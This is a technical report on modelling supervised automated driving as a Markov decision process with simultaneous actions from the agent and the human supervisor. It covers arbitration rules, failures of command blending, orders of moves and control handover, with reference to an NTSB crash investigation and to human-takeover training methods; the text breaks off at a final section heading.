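# Modelling human-in-the-loop driving as a Markov decision process with simultaneous agent and human actions

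## Supervised driving as a sequence of decisions

In human-in-the-loop driving, an automated system steers a car and controls its speed while a person watches and can act on the same car at any moment. Suppose the car is travelling at motorway speed and another car is stopped in the lane ahead. In the next tenth of a second, the system can hold its speed or brake, and the person can brake, steer or do nothing. The car's motion depends on both choices, and the drivers behind respond to that motion. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty, can describe this situation if each step includes an action from both the system and the person. Here, the *agent* is the automated driving policy, the *supervisor* is the person, and the *traffic environment* is everything else: the car's physics, the road and all other road users, including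 human drivers.

One such moment ended in a death in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February 2024. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the last seconds. A Ford was travelling in the centre lane of Interstate 10 with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free steering and speed control, switched on. It struck a Honda standing still in the same lane at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, out of concern that the sensors would misclassify signs and overpasses as cars and trigger unnecessary braking. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total, between longer looks at the infotainment screen. Neither he nor the system braked or steered. In the model,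 the agent's action was "hold speed" and the supervisor's was "do nothing" at every step, and both actions are needed to describe the crash.

Engineers use the model in two ways that call for different assumptions. One is the training drive, in which the supervisor keeps an agent safe while it learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a research vehicle this way on the campus roads of Tianjin University, using a method they call H-DSAC. The vehicle began with a random policy, and a human operator could override it at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 2.8 hours, although the paper gives roughly two. The agent's policy changes throughout such a drive, and the operator's corrections serve as training data for a car that should eventually drive without them.

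On the road, the agent's policy stays fixed between software updates, and the supervisor is whoever is sitting in the driver's seat. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of driving automation, so the driver remains responsible for watching the road and detecting hazards. The modeller wants to know how well the pair drives, including when the driver stops paying attention. Assuming an alert supervisor may lose little in the first setting, but on the road it leaves the hazard that the NTSB investigated out of the model. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) examines a further arrangement, conditional automation, in which the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, and may later have to resume control.

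### The ordinary Markov decision process

An ordinary MDP has one decision-maker and five parts, $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. A state $s$ in $S$ describes the situation at one step, for instance a speed of 33 metres per second and a gap of 120 metres to a stationary car. An action $a$ in $A$ is what the decision-maker does at that step. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. The reward $R(s, a)$ scores the step; progress raises it and a collision lowers it sharply. A reward is multiplied by the discount $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, once for each step it lies in the future. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

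A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the expected sum of discounted rewards for someone who starts there and follows the policy. The Bellman equation expresses that value through the values one step later:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

Replace the average over actions with a maximum and the equation describes the best achievable value:

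$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s')\Big]$$

An optimal policy consists of an action for each state that attains the maximum there. Near the stationary car, holding speed may earn more reward in the current step than braking. The second term corrects for this, since holding speed leads to states from which no later action can avoid the collision.

### Two actions in one step

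The two-action form splits the action set and leaves the rest of the structure alone:

$$(S, A_A, A_H, T, R, \gamma), \qquad T(s' \mid s, a_A, a_H), \qquad R(s, a_A, a_H)$$

Here $a_A$ is the agent's action, $a_H$ is the supervisor's, and the pair $(a_A, a_H)$ is the joint action. The two act simultaneously, in the sense that each chooses from the current state without seeing what the other chooses in that step. Write $\pi_A(a_A \mid s)$ for the agent's policy and $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$ for the supervisor's. The value of the pair is then

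$$V(s) = \sum_{a_A}\sum_{a_H} \pi_A(a_A \mid s)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s)\Big[R(s,a_A,a_H) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_A,a_H)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The product $\pi_A\,\pi_H$ is valid because the agent and the supervisor choose their actions simultaneously. If the supervisor could see the agent's choice first, the second factor would have to be $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_A)$. The maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation also cannot be applied as it stands, because the agent can maximise only over $a_A$ and needs a model of how the supervisor chooses $a_H$.

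The form goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). As *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* summarises, the players choose actions simultaneously and independently, and the current state and chosen actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Shapley's best-known result concerns two players with exactly opposed interests, whereas the agent and supervisor in the driving model above share a single reward.

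In *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019), the players learn each other's actions as soon as both have chosen. This assumption may not hold in a car, where the computer can register a press on the brake pedal, but the supervisor feels only the car's motion and has to infer the agent's command from it. If the supervisor's next choice depends on the agent's last command, the state should include that command.

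### What the state must hold

A variable belongs in the state if leaving it out would make the next step depend on the past. The car's own motion clearly belongs, and Li and colleagues describe it in the campus drives by speed, offset from the lane centre and heading relative to the lane. They represent the road by the next 30 checkpoints, with instructions such as "turn left", and other vehicles and obstacles by 240 distance readings derived from lidar. A single set of distances can leave out necessary information. It is the same whether the car 100 metres ahead is standing still or driving away at one's own speed, and these two cases call for different actions. Adding velocities or the last few sets of readings would fix this. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023) note in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* that modellers also add hidden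 variables for the intentions and preferences of other road users, which no sensor measures directly.

BlueCruise's cruise control counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never classified it as moving. The agent can therefore act differently towards a car that brakes to a halt in view and one that had already stopped before it came into range, even when the scene is otherwise the same. A model of this agent needs a flag for each vehicle that records whether the sensors have detected it moving.

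A snapshot of the traffic also leaves out who has control. If the supervisor presses a switch and drives on manually, the agent's later commands no longer reach the car, so the same traffic and the same $a_A$ lead to a different next state. Adding a mode variable to the state, with the values "agent" and "supervisor", restores the Markov property. Li and colleagues list no such variable in their state, but their model can do without one as long as the override applies afresh at each step.

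Attention belongs in the state for the same reason. If a driver who is looking at a screen brakes less often than one who is watching the road, then $\pi_H$ depends on where the driver is looking. In the Ford, the agent's behaviour also depends on it. The driver-monitoring camera triggers an alert after five seconds of looking away, and a forward look of 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so a model that predicts the alerts must include the timer's reading. During the last five seconds in San Antonio, the monitor wrongly classed the driver as attentive, so a modeller who used its output as the driver's attention would have put the wrong value in the state.

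Feng further distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding the scene and being able to control the car, which develop at different rates. The last two are largely hidden from the agent. A model with hidden state variables is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent acts on its observations and what they imply about the hidden variables. Such models are harder to fit and solve. Feng advises including a driver's history of prompts and replies when it explains differences in drivers' responses that the existing observations miss, and the same test suits other additions to the model.

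### The action sets and "do nothing"

The agent and supervisor may have the same kind of action or different kinds. In the campus drives, both supply steering and acceleration. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025), the driver and automation apply torque to the steering at the same time, and the model is a differential game, the continuous-time relative of Shapley's stochastic game. Giving both the same kind of action suits questions about how two commands combine. For questions about when people intervene, a short list of actions often works better, with "hold speed", "brake" and "change lane" for the agent and "watch", "brake" and "take over" for the supervisor. A model with so few actions needs far less data to fit, but it cannot distinguish a light touch on the brake from an emergency stop.

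Whichever kind the modeller picks, $A_H$ must contain "do nothing". The functions $T$ and $R$ require a value of $a_H$ at every step, and the probabilities in $\pi_H(\cdot \mid s)$ must sum to one, including at the great majority of steps, when the supervisor leaves the car alone. If the actions are steering and acceleration, zero cannot represent inaction wherever the supervisor's command replaces the agent's, because overriding with zero acceleration keeps the car at its present speed instead of letting the agent accelerate or brake. The supervisor's set therefore needs an extra element, $A_H = A_A \cup \{\varnothing\}$, where $\varnothing$ means no input.

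Shared steering is the exception, because the driver's and the automation's inputs add. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) computes the car's motion from the driver's input with weight $\lambda_D$ and the automation's with weight $\lambda_A$. A driver's input of zero contributes nothing, so it correctly represents inaction. When $\lambda_D = 0$, the driver's best input in that model is zero, because the model penalizes effort and the driver's input has no effect on the car.

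### The length of a step

At 74.7 mph a car travels 3.3 metres in a tenth of a second and 33 metres in a second. A one-second time step is therefore coarse for steering. It also makes the assumption of simultaneous actions less accurate, because a supervisor can notice the agent accelerating early in the step and press the brake before it ends. This is hardly possible in a tenth of a second, so with that step it is nearly accurate to assume that the agent and the supervisor each act without knowing the other's choice.

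When time steps are short, the model has to account for human delay. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) simulates a driver who has just taken over. The simulator updates 50 times a second, the driver decides ten times a second, and each control action waits in a queue for a set number of simulator updates before it reaches the car. Under the Markov test, the queue is part of the state because the car's next position depends on inputs the driver has given but the car has not yet received.

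The effects of the discount factor $\gamma$ and the supervisor probabilities also depend on the step length. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for 37% of its undiscounted value. With one-second steps it counts for 90%, which makes the modelled driver much more patient. Similarly, a 5% chance of braking in each tenth of a second, independent from step to step, amounts to a 40% chance over a second. Changing a model's step length therefore requires converting both $\gamma$ and the supervisor probabilities.

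The sampling rate of the recorded data also sets a limit. The Ford's driver-monitoring module stored the driver's gaze five times a second, just enough to register a 0.2-second look at the road. A log with one entry per second would miss most such looks.

### How driving papers usually write it

Many recent driving papers define an MDP with one action set and bring in the human by a separate rule. In H-DSAC, Li and colleagues start from $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$, with $P$ for the transition probabilities, and then let the human overwrite the agent:

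$$a_b = I(s,a)\,a_h + \big(1 - I(s,a)\big)\,a_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the learning agent's action, $a_h$ is the human's, $a_b$ is the action applied to the environment, and $I$ equals 1 when the human intervenes and 0 otherwise. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction in C-HAC, a second method from the same group. The construction is practical because standard learning algorithms expect one action per step, and if the aim is a car that drives alone, the final system will have no human driver to model anyway.

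The cost is that several modelling choices go unstated, beginning with the order of moves. The indicator $I(s,a)$ takes the agent's action as an input, so on paper the human sees the agent's proposal and then decides whether to replace it. That is a legitimate model, but it differs from simultaneous choice, and neither paper discusses the difference. A slip in the notation shows how easily the roles blur. Both papers write the policy that actually drives the car as

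$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\big(1 - I(s,a)\big) + \pi_h(a \mid s)\,G(s)$$

where $G(s)$ is the probability that the human intervenes. In C-HAC, $G(s)$ averages $I$ over the agent's actions. In H-DSAC as printed, it averages $I$ over the human's. Only the first version makes the probabilities in $\pi_b$ sum to one in general, because the human is reacting to what the agent proposes.

C-HAC also does not explicitly record "do nothing" ($\varnothing$) as a human action. It stores a human action only for steps at which the human intervened, and puts the other steps in a separate buffer with only the agent's action. An analyst can infer $\varnothing$ from the buffer in which a step is stored, but cannot tell from the record whether the supervisor watched and approved or was looking elsewhere.

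In other papers it is unclear whose decision the takeover is. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, write the process as $(S, A, P)$, with no reward. Their text describes experts who step in when they detect risky behaviour, which makes the takeover the supervisor's choice, with a probability to estimate from data. In their formula, the takeover is instead a fixed function of the situation, triggered when a weighted score of distance to obstacles, path error and departure from the predicted state passes a threshold. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) goes further and replaces the human supervisor with a rule-based driving program that has access to the simulator's complete ground truth. Its takeovers are consistent and easy to produce in bulk, but the program has the true position of every road user, which no person in a driver's seat has.

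## How two actions produce the next traffic state

Other road users cannot tell whether a braking command came from the agent or the supervisor. They see the car slow down. The car responds to one steering and pedal command at a time, the executed command $u$, so the transition function has two stages. An arbitration rule $g$ turns the joint action into $u$, and the traffic environment $P$ turns $u$ into the next state:

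$$T(s' \mid s, a_A, a_H) = \sum_{u} g(u \mid s, a_A, a_H)\, P(s' \mid s, u)$$

If $u$ takes continuous values, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose the agent holds speed, the supervisor brakes, and braking always overrides the agent. Then $g$ puts probability 1 on "brake", and $T$ equals $P(s' \mid s, \text{brake})$. If the override fails one time in ten, the next state follows the distribution $0.9\,P(s' \mid s, \text{brake}) + 0.1\,P(s' \mid s, \text{hold})$.

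This split assumes that the second factor depends only on $s$ and $u$, so once they are known, the joint action adds nothing to the prediction of $s'$. If the second factor could also depend on $a_A$ and $a_H$, any transition function could be split this way. Under the assumption, an engineer can read $g$ off the design of the car and estimate $P$ from driving data, including drives without a supervisor. The engineer can then compare two override designs by changing $g$ and leaving the traffic model alone. The data must record $u$, however, because a log of only the agent's commands would lead the engineer to attribute the supervisor's braking to the agent.

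Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, make the general case for this separation. In their framework, one party proposes an action, another evaluates it, and the result goes to the environment. They concede that a single transition function can express the same behaviour, but argue that it is harder to maintain, because changing a rule for accepting proposals that is encoded in the transition probabilities may mean revising many of them.

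### Other drivers' responses

The factor $P$ covers the car's physics and everyone else on the road. Let $a_O$ be the actions of all other road users in the step, $\pi_O$ their probabilities, and $F$ the physics that moves every vehicle:

$$P(s' \mid s, u) = \sum_{a_O} \pi_O(a_O \mid s)\, F(s' \mid s, u, a_O)$$

Here $\pi_O$ does not depend on $u$, which is reasonable for a step of a tenth of a second because the driver behind cannot react to braking that quickly. The driver reacts in a later step, once the state includes the car's deceleration and lit brake lights. With one-second steps, the driver behind may well react within the same step, so the factor becomes $\pi_O(a_O \mid s, u)$.

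The sum averages over outcomes, and averaging the other drivers' actions instead gives wrong answers. Suppose the driver behind brakes at 6 metres per second squared with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails to brake. The average deceleration is 5.4, and a model that always uses 5.4 may predict no rear-end collisions, even though the driver fails to brake one time in ten.

*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the choice of $\pi_O$ can vary. An automated car and a human-driven car start in adjacent lanes and must swap lanes before the road ends. In this report's terms, the human driver is part of the traffic environment. A simple model might predict that the human-driven car keeps its speed whatever the automated car does, or that its driver takes the automated car's plan as fixed and plans around it. Bansal and colleagues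 instead predict that the driver follows a joint plan that maximises a weighted sum of both cars' rewards. In their user study, human drivers merged sooner when the automated car gave its own reward a weight of 0.6 than when it ignored the human's reward, an effect of the automated car's driving that a constant-speed model leaves out.

If other drivers judge the car by its recent behaviour, such as whether it has just yielded, the state should include that behaviour. Otherwise, a $P$ fitted to drives with a cautious agent may mispredict the traffic around an assertive one.

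### Supervisor actions that do not move the car

A supervisor who looks up from a screen has done something, but the steering and pedals have not moved. To represent this, divide the state into $x$, the car and the traffic, and $z$, the supervisor's own condition, such as where the person is looking. The transition function becomes

$$T(x', z' \mid x, z, a_A, a_H) = \sum_u g(u \mid x, z, a_A, a_H)\, P(x' \mid x, u)\, Z(z' \mid x, z, a_A, a_H, u)$$

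where $Z$ describes how the supervisor's condition changes. For a glance at the road, $g$ returns the agent's command, exactly as it would for "do nothing", so the traffic evolves as it would have anyway. Only $z'$ differs. The glance can affect the traffic from the next step on, because a supervisor who is watching has different probabilities of braking.

The indicators and the horn are easy to overlook because they do not change the car's motion, but other drivers respond to them. If the supervisor can use them, the model should add them to $u$.

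*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm with a general transition function that takes both the robot's and the human's actions. In the shared-autonomy version, a person moves a joystick, but only the robot's actions move the arm. The joystick input serves as evidence about the person's goal. The robot's movements can also change that goal. With a probability called adaptability, the person switches to the goal the robot appears to pursue. A car that reads the steering wheel but gives it no weight would have the same structure, because the supervisor's action would inform the agent without directly affecting the car's motion.

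### Four arbitration rules

The simplest rule is a full switch, in which the supervisor's command replaces the agent's whenever there is one:

$$u = \begin{cases} a_H & \text{if } a_H \neq \varnothing \\ a_A & \text{if } a_H = \varnothing \end{cases}$$

In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used such a switch in experiments with 40 participants, who could override a learning agent by turning the steering wheel. The agent explored by adding random noise to its commands. That noise belongs in $\pi_A$ because it arises before the switch and an override removes it along with the rest of the command.

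A switch of control can also fail. In *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), a human who tries to take control from the automation succeeds with probability $p$, which represents interface delays and arbitration design. A driver who keeps trying needs $1/p$ steps on average.

A weighted blend sends the car an average of the two commands, $u = \lambda_H a_H + \lambda_A a_A$, usually with weights that sum to one. The human has full control when $\lambda_H = 1$ and the automation has full control when $\lambda_A = 1$, so a switch is a blend whose weights jump between 0 and 1. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* applies the blend to steer-by-wire cars, which have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. A detector monitors the driver's inputs over a sliding time window and shifts the weights when it infers a change of intention.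 Because the inputs in that window affect $u$, they belong in the state. Blending also requires numerical commands, since actions such as "brake" and "change lane" can't be averaged.

In a car with a mechanical steering column, the driver and the controller can both apply torque to the same wheel, an arrangement called haptic shared control. The torques add, and the angle follows from the sum:

$$\omega' = \omega + \frac{\Delta t}{J}\,(\tau_H + \tau_A - \tau_R), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \Delta t\,\omega'$$

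Here $\theta$ is the wheel's angle, $\omega$ its rate of turn, $J$ its inertia, $\Delta t$ the step length, $\tau_R$ the resistance from tyres and friction, and $\theta'$ the executed steering angle. The same two torques produce different angles depending on how the wheel was already moving, so $\theta$ and $\omega$ must be in the state. The driver also feels the controller's torque and can resist it by stiffening the arms. *Indirect Shared Control* notes that this gives the driver final authority only if the designers cap the controller's torque below what a person can resist. Blending the actions in software gives the driver no such feedback through the hands. In game models of steering, each party also chooses its torque in anticipation of the other's.

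A budget limits how often one party may override the other. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, apply one to an assistant that corrects a human player in two video games, so here the agent overrides the human. Each override lowers the budget $b$ by one, and at zero the human's action is always executed. The same rule can apply to a supervisor who may take over only a limited number of times in a test drive. In both cases $b$ must be in the state, because the same joint action in the same traffic produces a different $u$ once the budget runs out.

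The paper's pseudocode applies the override penalty incorrectly because its steps are in the wrong order. According to the text, the agent should receive a penalty if it tries to override with no budget left. But the pseudocode lowers the budget before testing whether it is zero, and replaces a forbidden override with the human's action before testing whether the agent's action differs from the human's. As a result, it penalises the last permitted override but not forbidden attempts. Storing the agent's proposal and the old budget first fixes both faults.

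### How a blend of two safe commands causes a collision

Put steering on a scale from −1, full left, to +1, full right, and place an obstacle straight ahead. The agent steers −0.4 to pass it on the left. The human steers +0.4 to pass it on the right. Either command alone would clear the obstacle, and with equal weights the blend is

$$u = 0.5 \times (-0.4) + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0$$

which takes the car straight at it.

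Adjusting the weights helps only a little. Suppose the car needs at least 0.3 of steering in either direction to get past the obstacle. With weight $\lambda$ on the human, the blend is $0.8\lambda - 0.4$, which is too small for every $\lambda$ between 0.125 and 0.875, three quarters of the possible weights. The human can't easily correct an equal-weight blend by steering harder either, because bringing $u$ up to 0.3 against the agent's −0.4 would take +1.0, the end of the scale. A single step of this does no harm, since either party may give way in the next, but the car will hit the obstacle if the disagreement lasts until it can no longer reach either side.

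Averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one because of the shape of the set of safe commands. In lane keeping, the safe steering commands often form one interval, and the average of two points in an interval stays inside it. An obstacle splits the interval in two, and the average of a command from each side can fall in the unsafe gap between them. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) attributes the problem to the safe set no longer being convex. It also lists linear blending, which averages commands in this way, among the most widely used methods in shared autonomy, so the fault is worth checking for.

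*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes an automated search over simulated scenarios for a robot arm with blended control. The search found collisions even when the simulated human was nearly optimal. In some of them, each input alone would have avoided the obstacle, but the two pointed to opposite sides of it.

*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) traces the fault to linear blending's assumption that each party has a single future course of action. A human who steers right might also accept passing on the left, but a blend cannot represent that. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) states as a theorem that linear blending is suboptimal when the model of either party has several distinct likely courses. The proposed alternative considers those courses and looks for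 one that is safe and close to what the operator wants. Unlike blending, it needs a good model of what the operator would accept.

A simpler repair is for the arbitration rule to test the blended command and fall back on one party's command if the blend is unsafe. Alternatively, the rule can pick one of the two commands at random, using the blending weights as probabilities, so that $g$ assigns probability 0.5 to each side and zero to the middle. The random choice must then persist for the whole manoeuvre, or the car will weave towards the obstacle, so the state needs a variable for the chosen side. When a supervisor has just grabbed the wheel, switching fully to their command is easier to defend than either repair.

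### Four orders of moves

The arbitration rule takes the joint action as given. The probability of each joint action depends on what each party knows when it acts, and driving models differ in what they assume about this knowledge.

| Order of moves | Probability of the joint action |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | $\pi_A(a_A \mid s)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$ |
| Agent sees the human's action first | $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)\,\pi_A(a_A \mid s, a_H)$ |
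| Human sees the agent's proposal first | $\pi_A(a_A \mid s)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_A)$ |
| One party in control at a time | $\pi_A(a_A \mid s)$ or $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$, depending on who has control |

When both policies are fixed, multiplying their action probabilities by $T$ and summing over the actions gives an ordinary Markov chain over traffic states, which *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) calls the induced Markov chain. One can compute the collision probability for a particular agent and supervisor from this chain without any optimisation.

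When the two parties act simultaneously, the joint probability of their actions is the product of their separate probabilities, given the state. Across a whole drive their actions will be correlated, since both brake for the same stopped cars. If the actions remain correlated given the state, either one party is responding to the other within the step, or both are responding to something the state omits, such as rain on the windscreen. Adding the missing variable to the state makes the product valid only in the second case.

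**The agent sees the human's action.** A computer can read the pedals and the wheel before it issues its own command. Tan and colleagues handle this order by attaching the human's action to the state, so that the agent acts in $\bar{s} = (s, a_H)$. The enlarged problem has the transition function

$$\bar{T}\big((s', a_H') \mid (s, a_H),\, a_A\big) = T(s' \mid s, a_A, a_H)\,\pi_H(a_H' \mid s')$$

The first factor gives the probability of the next traffic state, and the second gives the probability of the human's next action in that state. In Tan and colleagues' version, $T$ depends only on the agent's action, because the agent's output always goes to the environment. The agent accepts the human's choice by copying it. The result is an ordinary MDP on $S \times A_H$, which standard algorithms can solve. With 10,000 traffic states and three human actions, it has 30,000 states.

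Seeing the human's action helps the agent most when the human knows something the agent does not. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), the human pilot knows the goal, while the automated copilot sees only the rest of the state and the pilot's action. Similarly, a driver who begins to steer towards an exit gives the agent evidence of their goal. The hazard example later quantifies the value of such information.

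A controller can read the driver's input without producing this order. The controller in *Indirect Shared Control* observes the driver's steering at every step but computes its own desired steering without using it. It uses the observation only to form the weighted sum. The observation therefore affects $g$ but not $\pi_A$, so the probabilities still multiply as in the simultaneous case.

**The human sees the agent's proposal.** *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) gives this order an explicit form for drivers who take over from cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which cars exchange data to follow one another closely. The modelled driver's command is a linear function of the vehicle state $x$ and the machine's command $a_A$:

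$$a_H = M x + L\,a_A + c$$

The coefficients $M$, $L$ and $c$ can change from step to step. The matrix $L$ measures how strongly the driver responds to the machine's command. If $L$ were zero, the driver would respond only to the state. It is generally nonzero, so the machine can choose commands that guide the driver's response. This assumes that the driver knows each command as the machine issues it, perhaps from a display or a moving steering wheel.

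### The behaviour policy in HACO

Combining the full switch with a human who judges proposals gives a formula shared by several driving methods, including H-DSAC, which was used in the Tianjin campus drives. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) uses it in HACO, a method that trains a driving agent in simulation from human takeovers. The agent proposes $a_A$ with probability $\pi_A(a_A \mid s)$. The indicator $I(s, a_A)$ is 1 if the human rejects the proposal and 0 otherwise. After a rejection, the human draws a replacement from a distribution that HACO writes as $\pi_h$. This report writes it as $q(a \mid s)$ to distinguish it from the full supervisor policy $\pi_H$, which also covers doing nothing.

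A given command $u$ can reach the car in two ways. The agent may propose $u$ and the human let it pass, which has probability $\pi_A(u \mid s)\,(1 - I(s, u))$. Or the agent may propose some other command $a'$, or even $u$ itself, which the human rejects before choosing $u$ as the replacement. The probability of that, added up over all proposals, is

$$\sum_{a'} \pi_A(a' \mid s)\, I(s, a')\, q(u \mid s) = G(s)\, q(u \mid s), \qquad G(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi_A(a' \mid s)\, I(s, a')$$

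where $G(s)$ is the probability that the human rejects the agent's proposal. Adding the two gives HACO's behaviour policy, the distribution of commands that actually drive the car:

$$\pi_b(u \mid s) = \pi_A(u \mid s)\,\big(1 - I(s, u)\big) + G(s)\, q(u \mid s)$$

The first term sums to $1 - G(s)$ over all commands and the second to $G(s)$, so the total is 1.

Suppose the agent proposes "hold speed" with probability 0.7 and "brake" with 0.3. The human rejects every "hold speed" and replaces it with "brake" 80% of the time and "change lane" 20%. Then $G = 0.7$, and the car brakes with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$, changes lane with probability 0.14, and never holds its speed.

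The derivation takes $q$ outside the sum, which requires that the human's replacement action not depend on the proposal the human rejected. A supervisor who only softens the agent's steering violates this, because the correction then depends on the steering the agent proposed. Modelling such a supervisor requires $q(u \mid s, a')$, and the sum no longer reduces to $G(s)$ times a single distribution.

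HACO is also unclear about what the human sees. The indicator takes the agent's action as an argument, but the description of the algorithm has the human decide "by observing current state". Wu and colleagues write the indicator as $I(s)$, a random event that depends on the state alone. If the human in the example takes over 70% of the time whatever the agent proposes, the takeover rate is the same as before, but "hold speed" now reaches the car with probability $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, where before it never did. With $I(s, a_A)$, the agent can learn to avoid a takeover in the current step by proposing a better action, whereas with $I(s)$ it can only learn to avoid the states in which takeovers happen.

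Shekhar and colleagues use the same order, but in their model the human accepts the agent's proposal with probability $\rho(s, a)$ and otherwise follows their own policy. Replacing $1 - I$ with $\rho$ in the formulas above gives the distribution of executed commands, so HACO's rule is the special case where every acceptance probability is 0 or 1.

### Handing control from one party to the other

In the remaining order, one party drives and the other waits. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) defines a semi-autonomous system by seven parts: actors, states, actions, a transition function, costs, goal states and live states. Each state records who is in control, written $m$ below. Each action pairs a driving action $a$ with the actor $\hat{m}$ who should have control next. A state is live if the actor in control can drive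 there.

The transition function uses $T_m$, which describes how the world changes when actor $m$ drives, and a control-transfer function $K$, which gives the outcome of an attempted handover:

$$T_+(s', m' \mid s, m, a, \hat{m}) = \begin{cases} T_m(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } m = \hat{m} = m' \\ T_m(s' \mid s, a)\, K(m' \mid s, m, \hat{m}) & \text{if } m \neq \hat{m} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

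During an attempted handover, the current controller keeps driving, and the next controller is uncertain. In the application, each step covers a whole road between two intersections. The human can drive on every road but the vehicle can drive itself only on some, so the plan must return control to the human before the car reaches a road where it cannot drive itself. A separate POMDP models the process of alerting a distracted driver second by second, and its solution supplies $K$. If the driver does not respond, the car pulls over.

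The zero in the last line means that control cannot change hands in a step unless the plan called for it. The model therefore suits a car that arranges its handovers in advance. It leaves out unplanned takeovers, which matter for supervision, such as when a driver takes the wheel after seeing a stopped vehicle that the car has missed.

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, had earlier divided such systems into two types. A type I system plans as if no human could intervene, while a type II system includes human interventions and their uncertainty in its model. He calls a type II system strong if it always stays in a safe state under a given model of the human, and he insists that a realistic model should allow for late responses and mistakes.

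Banik and Hovakimyan's *Flip-Team* lets either the human or the automation start a handover. Both choose simultaneously whether to act on the control switch, even though only one of them is driving. Control passes from the human to the automation only if both act. It passes from the automation to the human for certain if both act, and with probability $p$ if only the human does. If only the automation acts, control stays where it is, so the automation cannot hand the car to someone who has not responded.

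The two share a single cost, and the model is equivalent to an MDP with two actors. Let $v_A$ and $v_H$ be the expected future costs if the automation or the human has control next, and let $c_A$ and $c_H$ be the costs of acting on the switch. While the automation drives, the pair compares three totals:

- both stay idle: $v_A$
- the human alone attempts an override: $p\,v_H + (1-p)\,v_A + c_H$
- both act: $v_H + c_H + c_A$

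The best choice is the action with the smallest of the three totals, and a builder should compare them directly. The published theorem uses thresholds instead, which can give a different answer. With $p = 0.1$, $c_H = 1$, $c_A = 0.5$ and $v_A - v_H = 1$, the totals above $v_H$ are 1 for staying idle, 1.9 for a lone override and 1.5 for a joint handover. Staying idle has the smallest total, but the theorem's thresholds give the joint handover. The proof compares each of these two options with a lone override, but does not compare them with each other.

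Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) combine several of these arrangements in one decision problem. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, they propose that the planner treat the terms of interaction as part of the state, so that it can account for how asking for help now affects the human's engagement later. *From Proposal to Execution* defines the state as the task, a level of autonomy and a level of attention. An interpretation function maps the joint action and the levels of autonomy and attention to a label, such as "teleoperation", "full autonomy", "advice", "authorization" or "recovery". Each label has its own rule for what gets executed, so in driving terms the function selects which $g$ applies. The model remains an MDP as long as autonomy and attention are observable.

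A test of the advice rule used a simulated grid with three bridges and a formula in place of human participants. At the square above one bridge, the probability that the human accepts the advice to cross rises from 0.47 at the lowest of five attention levels to 0.86 at the highest. With the map unchanged, the planner's best advice is to go elsewhere at the three lowest levels and to cross at the two highest.

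Two features of the model need attention before it is applied to a supervised car. First, the planner maximises over both parties' interaction-level actions, so it chooses whether the human takes part in an exchange, and only the human's acceptance is random. If the supervisor may ignore a request or intervene without one, those choices need to come from $\pi_H$. Second, the interpretation function does not depend on the task state. If a car blends commands in normal driving but gives the supervisor full control when a collision is near, the terms of interaction would need to include a variable for that danger.

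### When two moves count as simultaneous

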